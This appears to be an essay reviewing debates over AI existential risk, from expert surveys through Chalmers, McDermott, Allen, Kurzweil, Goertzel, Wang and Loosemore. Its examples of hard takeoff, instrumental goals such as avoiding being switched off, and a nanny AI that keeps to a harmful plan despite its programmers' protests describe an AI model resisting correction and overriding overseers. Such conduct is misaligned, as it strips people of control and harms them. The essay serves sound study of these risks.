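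Other replies disputed that the experts were united. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed well-known researchers who took the danger seriously, including Russell, McAllester, Shane Legg, Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Scott Alexander, who wrote it, didn't think the field had split into two camps. In his reading, the sceptics kept arguing that nobody was near human-level AI and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the movement to reduce AI risk did too.

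In 2016 Etzioni asked AAAI's Fellows, its most distinguished members, when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. He presented this as evidence that the experts saw no threat. But he had asked about timing, and someone who expects superintelligence in thirty years may be very worried about it.

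Replying to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) emphasized the problem of giving a machine the right objectives, which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had stated clearly in 1960 and nobody had yet solved. In his response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that everyone should avoid personal attacks.

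### How professional opinion moved

Selman co-chaired the 2009 panel. In slides for a talk called *Intelligence Explosion*, published by the Future of Life Institute, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the outside warnings alarmist. He wrote that five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

Selman's main explanation was that machines had finally begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had built systems for planning, reasoning and search on the assumption that something else would supply the perception. Once machines could perceive, those older techniques became much more useful. He added that the core ideas behind deep learning dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on neural networks, and the field had not predicted their success.

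In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. His forecast failed a month later, when Google announced a program that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the program was only associating objects with words.

Tom Mitchell, another member of the panel, explained his change of view in terms similar to Hanson's. He told The New Yorker that AI is very far away if the brain is a million separate evolved tricks, but may not be if it is something like 23 general mechanisms that work together. He said machine vision had turned out not to need a million tricks, and he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were gaping holes.

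These researchers had revised their view of the pace of AI more than their view of the danger. Horvitz said in January 2015 that he didn't think people would lose control of AI. That October he and Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, published an article on the risks of AI in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. It dealt mostly with software bugs, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, awkward handovers between machines and people, and effects on jobs. Unlike the 2009 report, the article gave a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, which is that it runs against what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms for learning and reasoning. But Horvitz and Dietterich allowed that machines that redesign themselves might make significant jumps in ability.

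A 2016 survey of authors from two leading machine learning conferences found the same mixture of views. According to Slate Star Codex, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely. That is far from the "overall skepticism" of the 2009 panel, although that panel was a much smaller and more senior group. Of those surveyed, 63% said working on the problem of advanced machines with the wrong goals was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

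The most useful later comparison is Katja Grace and colleagues' late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, depending on how the question was worded. That is about the same as the 2008 Oxford conference's estimate, which sounded alarming then, though the panel's phrase "low likelihood" might still cover it. Both surveys may be skewed, since people interested in the subject may be more likely to answer.

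In May 2023 more than a hundred professors of AI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. McAllester's 2024 lecture slides, *AI Safety*, open with that statement. But not all AAAI members expected AGI soon. AAAI surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a second presidential panel, which reported in 2025. About three quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

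### What has been overtaken

The forecasts about timing have mostly aged badly, and the minority's have aged better.

| Who and when | Forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester, 2009 | Easy conversation with computers arrives first, well before a chain reaction | Chatbots reached the public in 2022 |
| Legg, before 2015 | An AI boom around 2020, then human-level AI in the mid-2020s, which many people won't accept has happened | The boom came, and people dispute the rest |
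| Brooks, 2014 | With great luck, a lizard's intentionality within 30 years | Software agents plan and carry out long tasks |
| Etzioni, 2014 | Programs can't pass a fourth-grade science test | In 2019 his own institute's program scored over 90% on the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade one |
| Etzioni, 2015 | Nothing remotely like AI in five to ten years | General-purpose chatbots arrived in seven |

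Brooks's claim that narrow success doesn't generalize was accurate about the systems of 2014. He developed it in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), and later gave the example of a program that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park". A person who could write that label could also describe the shape of a Frisbee and say roughly how far people can throw one, but the program could do neither. Present models can label the photograph and do both. One of the "important unknowns" in Selman's slides was whether a machine could work out what was made of Styrofoam when a large ball crashed through a table. Present models can do this too.

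His doubts about robots have held up much better. Engineers have since connected language models to robots, something he said nobody was really trying to do, but no robot has hands as capable as a person's. In September 2025 he argued that the humanoid robots then attracting investment would not learn dexterity from videos, because video carries no information about touch. Robohub reported in November 2026 that AI100, a long-running study of AI that Horvitz started at Stanford, lists AI with a physical body among the field's open grand challenges.

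This makes us safer only if a dangerous AI would need hands to do harm, as Brooks assumed. Tallinn had imagined a program that did its damage by choosing which packets to send over the internet, and a capable machine could also persuade or pay people to do physical work.

Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is still correct, but it is no longer very reassuring. The calculator in his analogy doesn't start making its own calculations, but many companies now build machines that choose their own next step, because customers want them. One is Vercept, which Etzioni co-founded in 2025 and whose software operates a computer on the user's behalf.

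The panel's doubt about an intelligence explosion has held up better. AI now helps to improve AI, but no system has yet undergone the runaway process I. J. Good described, and researchers still disagree about whether one will. The Fellows who told Etzioni in 2016 that superintelligence wouldn't arrive within ten years were right.

### Where these objections landed

The panel disputed the high estimates by calling the radical outcomes unlikely, but it didn't say which step in the argument fails. It also disputed that the estimates justified acting on the danger, and advised people to concentrate on shorter-term problems. Horvitz criticized the people warning of the danger when he made his remark about the Rapture. Etzioni disputed the premise that an intelligent machine will act for itself, and argued separately that precautions could lead to deaths.

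Both he and Brooks mainly disputed another premise, that AGI might arrive soon enough to matter. Karnofsky had counted this among the minor objections in 2012, and the invented calculation that gave 0.18 shows why he may have been right. Its first factor was a 0.5 chance of AGI this century. Someone who agreed with Brooks might have cut that to 0.02, which lowers the total to 0.0072, below Yudkowsky's threshold. But the other three factors, which multiply to 0.36, describe what happens if AGI arrives, so doubts about when it will arrive don't change them. If the same person now thinks AGI this century is 95% likely, the total rises to about 0.34. They would need a different objection to lower it again, such as Hanson's doubts about a sudden jump.

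## Paul Allen and Drew McDermott on whether self-improvement must accelerate

The Asilomar panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, but its chairs did not explain which part of the idea was wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers thought academics had avoided the subject because it seemed speculative, leaving it to internet forums, popular books and SI's workshops. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he set the idea out as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to name the premise they rejected. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, was one of the few critics who named one. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued against a different version of the idea in 2011.

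### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Each premise also depends on nothing stopping intelligent beings from using their abilities. A nuclear war could stop them, or people could decide not to build such machines. He thought a lack of will was the most likely obstacle.

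For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to copy, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Almost every program ever written could be better, so he expected that a programmed or trained AI could be improved too. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't either, because a more faithful copy is no smarter than the original.

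The third premise is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. If each machine builds a more intelligent successor and the gains don't shrink, the series eventually reaches AI++. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and AI++ means a hundred times the human level, 49 generations are enough.

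Chalmers thought opponents would do best to attack this thesis. They could argue that intelligence might have an upper limit, that more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or that returns might diminish. He doubted that returns would diminish, because small differences in ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

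The example shows only that a slightly better mind can matter enormously when an invention is just within its reach. Thousands of very able people have worked on computers since Turing, and hardly any have contributed as much as he did, which looks more like diminishing returns than proportional ones.

### McDermott's converging series

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics, of whom only three, including McDermott, engaged with his argument in detail.

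McDermott pointed out that a series of improvements can go on forever and still produce only a limited total gain. If the first improvement adds 1 unit of intelligence, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, the total approaches 2 but never passes it. Chalmers had considered a similar case himself, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and then 2.5%. The table compares that case with two others, taking the human level as 1.

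| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | Passes 100 at generation 49 and keeps growing |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, halving each time | 1.21 | Never reaches 1.22 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, or 10% divided by the generation number | 1.33 | Has no limit, but needs more than 10^19 generations to pass 100 |

The last row shows that gains can shrink forever without the total converging, though at that pace the difference would hardly matter to anyone.

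Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition. The argument requires every step to be at least as large as the first, so its steps can't shrink. This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but leaves open whether machines could keep taking steps that large. Chalmers accepted that this was the real question, and was disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it.

Chalmers also noted that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version, such as the logarithm of the first. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a machine that becomes ten times as capable each year gains only one unit a year. Whether intelligence would accelerate therefore depends on the measure, and the sensible choice is something people care about, such as how quickly a machine does research.

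McDermott also doubted that people could extend any of the proposed methods of building AI indefinitely, according to *Introduction*, guest editor Awret's (2012) overview of the journal's special issue. Hardware breakthroughs, for example, come in unpredictable jumps. Chalmers answered that he needed extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which might be a small step, and that more intelligent machines would find new methods themselves.

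McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, went further and claimed that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. If P = NP, a computer that can quickly check the answer to a problem can also quickly find it, which most computer scientists think is false. His proof required each improved program to quickly solve every problem, up to some growing size, in a class of notoriously hard ones. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that an intelligence explosion does not require this, because the machine only has to become far better than people, who can't solve those problems quickly either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed with them.

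McDermott also conceded that it would be surprising if the lowest intelligence that can build a civilization were the highest possible, and that there might be hundreds of machines more intelligent than any human. Chalmers asked readers to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Faster hardware and more copies might produce something like this even if each machine were only a little more intelligent than a person. Muehlhauser had made the same point about a computing overhang.

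McDermott's objection disputes the premise of a sudden jump to overwhelming power. The invented calculation gave that jump a probability of 0.5. Halving it would lower the probability of catastrophe by SI's route from 0.18 to 0.09. The probability by the slower path would rise to 0.0375, for a total of about 0.13, compared with 0.205 before. However, if the series of improvements converges well above the human level, people would still be left with machines they can't outwit.

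McDermott also objected to acting on the danger, arguing that environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war deserved more attention. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, still leaving millions to work on the environment.

The best test of Good's reasoning in the exchange came from a teacher at one of Chalmers's talks, who pointed out that it seems to apply to teaching. If someone trains a teacher who is better than any other, including at training teachers, that teacher can train a still better one, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. This doesn't happen, presumably because pupils' brains limit what even the best teacher can achieve. A supporter of the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different. The obvious difference is that a designer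 can replace the machine's "brain", but each replacement may be a smaller improvement than the last.

### The complexity brake

Allen had paid for a large institute to map the brain, so he had some idea of how hard it is to understand. In October 2011 he and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. The title played on Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, the article appeared just before that year's Singularity Summit, the conference SI ran.

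Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045. He based this on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technologies such as computer chips improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself increases. He concluded that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) presented this claim alongside Allen and Greaves's reply.

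Allen and Greaves answered that this is not a physical law, and that such trends "work until they don't". Faster chips would only run today's software faster, and a singularity also requires much smarter software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides the rest of their case by three ways programmers might get that software: working out scientifically how the brain thinks, copying a brain without fully understanding it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed by 2045, and that even copying a brain would require a much better understanding of how its parts behave.

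Paul Allen and Mark Greaves based their case mainly on the "complexity brake". They argued that as scientists look more closely at a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance makes the next one harder. They said that neuroscientists, for example, keep finding more variation between neurons the closer they look. They also thought that major insights come at irregular intervals and that progress in brain science has looked nothing like an exponential curve. In a passage collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they concluded that the singularity would be "a very long time coming".

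AI Impacts found Allen and Greaves's article too qualitative to evaluate. Readers can't judge whether 34 years is long enough just from knowing that progress is slow and there is a long way to go. They would also need measurements of progress in brain science and AI, which the article didn't provide.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his book but seemed not to have read it, since Allen cited only a 2001 essay. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) gives extracts of his main arguments. He said the laws of thermodynamics aren't basic physical laws either. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is very predictable, and he thought the same was true of technology projects. He also argued that when one kind of technology reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes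 did, the pressure to find a replacement grows.

Kurzweil also used the size of the genome to argue that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen thought. He estimated that our genes hold only tens of millions of bytes of information about the brain's design. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so most of its structure must be repetition. Learning adds far more information, but an AI can learn too.

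The comparison with a gas is weak because a gas contains trillions of trillions of molecules, while technology has had only a handful of major shifts. The genome argument limits how much there is to find, but we can infer little from it about how long the search will take. A twenty-character password, for example, takes up only twenty bytes but is practically impossible to guess.

Even so, later events favoured Kurzweil's picture of the brain over Allen's. Developers built language models from one simple design repeated many times, and the models learned nearly everything else. Allen and Greaves had written that people couldn't create the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Programs that talk, write code and prove theorems arrived without any such understanding. Kurzweil was wrong to expect that brain scans would guide AI, as they contributed little.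 The complexity brake still seems a fair description of neuroscience, but engineers made progress in AI without depending on neuroscience.

Allen and Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date for the singularity and the rate of progress he predicted. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day and did not discuss whether it would be dangerous. Kurzweil was an optimist who hoped people would copy their minds into the new machines and in a sense live forever, so a reader could agree with all of Allen's article without becoming less worried about Unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky had already separated Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, as Chalmers noted. The argument in SI's 2010 paper did not depend on AGI arriving by 2045. Chalmers agreed with Allen that software was the bottleneck and that nobody was close to the right algorithms, but still listed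 "an end to the human race" among the potential dangers.

Someone persuaded by Allen might cut the chance of AGI this century from 0.5 to 0.4, because they now consider AGI unlikely before 2050. In the invented calculation, that lowers the probability of each route to catastrophe by a fifth and the total from 0.205 to 0.164.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The complexity brake could still apply to an AI that does its own research. If every advance is harder than the last, a machine that keeps getting smarter might only just keep up with the rising difficulty. Yudkowsky addressed this possibility in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a 40,000-word report for MIRI. The announcement post, *New report*, presented it as a more compact successor to his debate with Hanson. The report examines what return an investment in thinking brings, whether a mind can reinvest that return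 to make itself smarter, and whether the process then dies out or grows explosively.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the pace of self-improvement depends on the difficulty of each improvement. Suppose an AI at level L does L units of research a year and builds on all the research done so far. It starts at level 1, with one unit done.

| Total research needed to reach level L | What happens | Time to reach level 10 |
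|---|---|---|
| √L | Level grows without limit within a year | About 8 months |
| L | Level doubles every 8 months or so | 2.3 years |
| L² | Level rises by half a unit every year | 18 years |
| L³ | Level rises more and more slowly | About 150 years |

In the second half of the table, the difficulty of research grows faster than the AI's ability, but progress continues. In this model, progress speeds up whenever the total difficulty grows more slowly than the square of the level. Progress would halt below some level, as in McDermott's series, only if reaching that level took an infinite amount of work. So progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns, though acceleration alone doesn't imply an explosion within weeks.

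A converging series can also support the case for an explosion. In a 1996 essay that he later disowned, Yudkowsky imagined AIs that double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the AIs now think twice as fast, and the two after that take six months and three months. The times add up to four years, so in this scenario speed passes any finite level within four years, though real computers would reach physical limits first.

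In the 2013 report Yudkowsky tried to estimate the returns from evidence such as the history of chess programs, chips and human ancestors. Brains use a lot of energy, so he argued that evolution would have kept enlarging them only if extra brain tissue was becoming more worthwhile, presumably because the brain's algorithms were improving. The argument is ingenious but indirect. Bigger brains might have evolved because people had to outwit one another, or because better food made them easier to fuel. The argument also concerns what evolution gains by adding neurons, whereas an AI would be redesigning itself. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have settled the matter, and he asked both sides to write down return curves that evidence could refute.

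The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest case for doubt in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks that predicting such extraordinary growth requires very strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, that physical resources run short, and that a process with many steps can move only as fast as its slowest one. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only steady gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling adds a roughly similar number of rating points.

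In the chess example, whether progress looks steady or exponential depends on the scale. Ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, and a program that gains points steadily becomes exponentially harder to beat.

The evidence that ideas get harder to find is also less decisive than it looks. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. That is only about four doublings of researchers, while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, each doubling would have come sooner than the last. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is a better reply to this argument, because the time engineers need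 to build factories and test the results would still limit progress.

Thorstad, like McDermott, objects to a premise, but he attacks the support for it and doesn't try to prove it false. His objection should lower a reader's confidence in an explosion, but it doesn't establish by how much. It is also compatible with smaller upheavals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, warns that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Such a burst could be dangerous even if progress then slowed drastically.

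AI now helps with AI research, but even a large speed-up at a laboratory wouldn't be enough to tell whether self-improvement accelerates progress. If researchers work twice as fast but each new improvement takes twice as much work as the last, progress continues at the old pace. Acceleration depends on how the speed-up compares with the growth in difficulty, and the two are hard to separate because laboratories also keep adding computing power and staff.

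Chalmers's thesis is about machines that design their own successors. To measure the returns he and McDermott disagreed about, researchers would need at least two generations of such machines, so they could compare what each generation built.

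## AGI researchers who denied that catastrophe is the default: Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Richard Loosemore

Brooks and Allen argued against alarm on the grounds that AGI was very far off. Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Richard Loosemore were trying to build AGI, so they couldn't rely on that argument. Goertzel had popularized the term "artificial general intelligence" with a book he edited in 2005, and he led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Wang, at Temple University, was developing the reasoning system NARS and edited the field's journal. Loosemore taught at Wells College in New York State, and in 2012 he and Goertzel published a chapter arguing that an intelligence explosion was probable.

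Goertzel, Wang and Loosemore believed that human-level machines were possible, but denied that such a machine would probably wipe out humanity unless somebody first proved it safe. They also had a stake in the question, because if the Singularity Institute was right, they should have stopped their work.

### Goertzel's version of SI's argument

In 2008 SI and Goertzel's company Novamente paid to start OpenCog. Goertzel was SI's director of research for a while, though he says OpenCog was the only research he directed. SI later dropped the project. When he wrote about SI on his blog in 2010, its sympathizers posted many objections in the comments. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

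Goertzel (2010) replied that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He used "Scary Idea" for the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could kill everyone, and thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI could too, but he disputed that this outcome was highly likely.

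Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He asked readers to send him a link if one existed. Meanwhile he put together an argument from things he had often heard SI's people say:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
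2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift to something with no respect for ours.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly improves itself, is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect our right to exist.

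His complaint was mostly fair. SI's official 2010 paper gave no probability, Chalmers's formal argument stops at the arrival of superintelligence, and in 2012 Karnofsky also had to write out SI's premises himself.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows from the premises. He called the first "reasonably plausible", though he wasn't convinced of it, and agreed much less with the other three. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before some machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds on the fourth premise.

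Goertzel gave no probability, and not knowing the odds justifies less optimism than his tone suggested. In the invented calculation that gave 0.18, the last factor was a 0.9 chance that the AGI's goals are incompatible with ours. Someone with no idea might put it at 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, roughly the level Yudkowsky named in 2011. To bring this route below 1%, the last factor would have to fall below 0.05, and Goertzel never claimed to know that unproven AGIs nearly always turn out well. His objection counts against an estimate near 100%, but his case against an estimate of 10% depends mostly on his doubts about a takeoff.

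### Nobody builds a mind at random

Goertzel did not challenge the premise about random minds in 2010, but he did in 2025, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He granted that a random mind would probably not care about humans but wrote that choosing one would be "a very bizarre and difficult thing to do". He argued that people will instead build "mind children", which start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

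He is right that the rarity of a kind of mind proves little by itself. There are about 4 × 10^28 ways to fill twenty spaces with letters and blanks, and almost none of them make sense in English, but people who type twenty characters to a friend make sense nearly every time. To infer anything from rarity, we also need to know how the builder chooses which mind to build.

Yudkowsky described the enormous range of possible minds to stop readers from assuming that any intelligent machine would share the desires all humans share. SI's writers mostly did not imagine designers choosing blindly from that range. If a designer is trying to copy human values, the argument for catastrophe depends on the second premise. Human values may be like an English sentence, which is still readable with a few wrong letters, or like a password, which fails if even one character is wrong. Goertzel's evidence that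 they are like the sentence is that human values have varied a great deal and humanity is still here. But all that variation took place inside human brains, among people who needed one another, so it is only weak evidence about a machine that doesn't need us.

Muehlhauser pressed a different point on Goertzel in a long written exchange. In January 2012 they agreed, among other things, that AGI was likely this century and was a potential existential risk. In April, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) discussed "convergent instrumental goals", which are goals, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, that are useful for almost any purpose. Muehlhauser recommended a paper by Bostrom on the subject and asked Goertzel which parts did not persuade him. The argument from these goals is better than the one about random minds because it also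 covers machines whose goals people chose with care. For example, an AGI built to cure diseases would have a use for more computers and money.

### Proof or experiment

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical computer would rely on the current understanding of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and nobody knows how to turn the fuzzy notion of "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any machine with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own paper design, GOLEM, came closer to provable Friendliness than anything SI had published, but it would have needed far too much computing power to build.

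The argument from physics is too strong, since it would also count against certifying bridges, which engineers do under assumptions that physicists might one day revise. The more serious objection is that "safe" is hard to define, and the Singularity Institute agreed that it is.

Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants and robot butlers, and study both their ethics and their thinking. Researchers could then work out a theory, and humanity could decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. This is close to the testing Karnofsky wanted, and Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky applies here too. Goertzel was more worried that "nasty humans" would misuse the early machines. He also thought waiting would do harm, because AGI might cure diseases. He joked that if commenters on his blog were right to call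 him a mass murderer, then people who delayed AGI were killing his grandma.

This half of the post disputes what the risk implies people should do. If AGI can't be proved safe, demanding a proof amounts to demanding that nobody build it, and Goertzel was sure people would build it anyway. But the lack of a proof doesn't make AGI any safer.

### Wang: educating a machine

Pei Wang thought SI was worrying about a kind of machine that nobody would ever build. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, a condition he thought every real mind faces. By this definition AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, isn't intelligent at all, because it has unlimited computing power. Wang thought most of SI's conclusions applied to machines like AIXI and had little bearing on NARS, his own AI system.

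His account of goals follows from this definition:

1. Designers can give the system any goals they like at the start.
2. The system works out further goals from those, using its beliefs about how to achieve them.
3. Its beliefs come from experience and are often wrong or incomplete, so the new goals needn't be logical consequences of the old ones, and they may conflict with them.
4. In time, the new goals may have more influence on what it does than the original ones.

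People develop in a similar way. A boy who takes up the violin to please his father may still practise every day thirty years later, long after his father has died. Wang concluded that a friendly AI would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". Nobody can require parents to give birth only to babies who will never commit a crime. Designers who fixed a machine's goals, experience and knowledge might be able to guarantee its behaviour, but he thought the result would be an ordinary computer program.

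He had two further objections to Friendliness by design. He wondered where the specification of good goals would come from, since people rarely agree about anything. He also argued that a machine with perfect goals could still do damage in a new situation out of ignorance.

Muehlhauser replied that Wang had confused two kinds of goals. An AGI's instrumental goals, which it adopts as means to an end, will certainly change with experience. But it has the same reason to keep its final goals that Gandhi has to refuse the pill. And if we know the final goals of a very capable machine, we can predict a good deal. For example, a superintelligence that only wants to finish Super Mario Bros. within half an hour will finish it, whatever route it takes.

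This answers Wang only if his machines have final goals in that sense. The violinist doesn't seem to have one set of goals marked "final" that he guards against change. People do sometimes protect their values, as Gandhi would, but their values also drift without their noticing. NARS gives its original purposes no special protection, so Wang could say that Muehlhauser was again describing a different kind of machine.

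Muehlhauser and Wang also disagreed about what to do. Muehlhauser wanted to slow down research on AI capabilities and speed up research on AI safety. Wang had written that people could achieve more safety only through more research on all the related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether that held for every subject, including the experiments in which the virologist Ron Fouchier had altered bird flu. Wang answered that nobody yet had the evidence to ask others to slow down, and that people can't learn how to make AGI safe before they know how to build it. He thought they would learn most of what they need to know from "baby AGIs", much as parents learn from their children. Muehlhauser pointed to a list of open problems that people could work on without any AGI, such as finding out what humans really want.

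One reader drew a conclusion Wang hadn't intended, that if building an AGI is like raising a child, only less predictable, it sounds like a bad thing to attempt, since plenty of children grow up to be awful people. This reader thought Wang had made a strong argument against funding research on guaranteed safety, but no argument against cutting the funding for AGI. Another reader answered that most children grow up to be average people, not Bond villains. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

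Wang disputes the second of the six points in Karnofsky's summary, that an AGI will have a fixed utility function and maximize it. His objection undermines SI's picture of a machine relentlessly pursuing one badly written goal, but it equally undermines SI's hope of writing a good one, so it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about how AGI turns out. He doesn't estimate how often a well-educated machine would go wrong.

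### Loosemore's nanny

Of the three, only Loosemore claimed that the catastrophe stories make no sense. The title of his 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had written that a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a similar story from Yudkowsky, an AI learns from photographs to recognize smiling people, and when it becomes powerful enough it fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

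The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already objected in 2006 that this AI is clever enough to control the galaxy and too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Loosemore generalized the objection. If a person seriously proposed to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains and keeping them in bottles, we would doubt that person's sanity, and he found it odd to call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same thing. (Karnofsky had made a related remark in 2012, that a program people call intelligent may turn out to be friendly for the same reasons.)

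Loosemore imagined the programmers telling the nanny that its reasoning can go wrong and that a design error has led it to act against their intentions, as with the drip. He argued that the story works only if the machine answers that it doesn't care. He called the assumption behind this answer the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, the machine treats its conclusions as final, even though it must know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. He thought no coherent mind could tolerate that contradiction, so even the worst-designed AGI would redesign itself to remove it and so make itself safe.

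Loosemore blamed the mistake on designs in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and picks whatever scores highest on a utility function. He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many loose constraints as possible. No single goal statement controls such a system, so an error in one cannot ruin it. He noted that nobody had built a human-level mind of the first kind, while the roughly seven billion human minds were of the second kind.

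### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of this objection in 2011. He thought people who made it were picturing a ghost in the machine, a sensible mind that reads its own code and overrules the silly parts, when there is nothing there but the code. The usual reply to Loosemore builds on that. As the LessWrong post *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains it, Yudkowsky's machine understands the programmers' protests and knows they didn't want the drip, but carries on because nobody programmed it to want what they want.

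Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose one nanny AI scores outcomes by the dopamine in people's brains, so that the drip scores 10 and ordinary life scores 4. When the programmers protest, the machine revises its opinion of what they wanted, but the scores remain 10 and 4. It therefore goes ahead with the drip without claiming to be infallible.

Suppose a second nanny tries to do what its programmers meant. It scores giving people the drip at +10 if they want it and −100 if they don't, and leaving them alone at 0. If it starts out 95% sure that they want the drip, the expected score is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. After the protest it is only 1% sure, so the expected score falls to about −99 and it stops.

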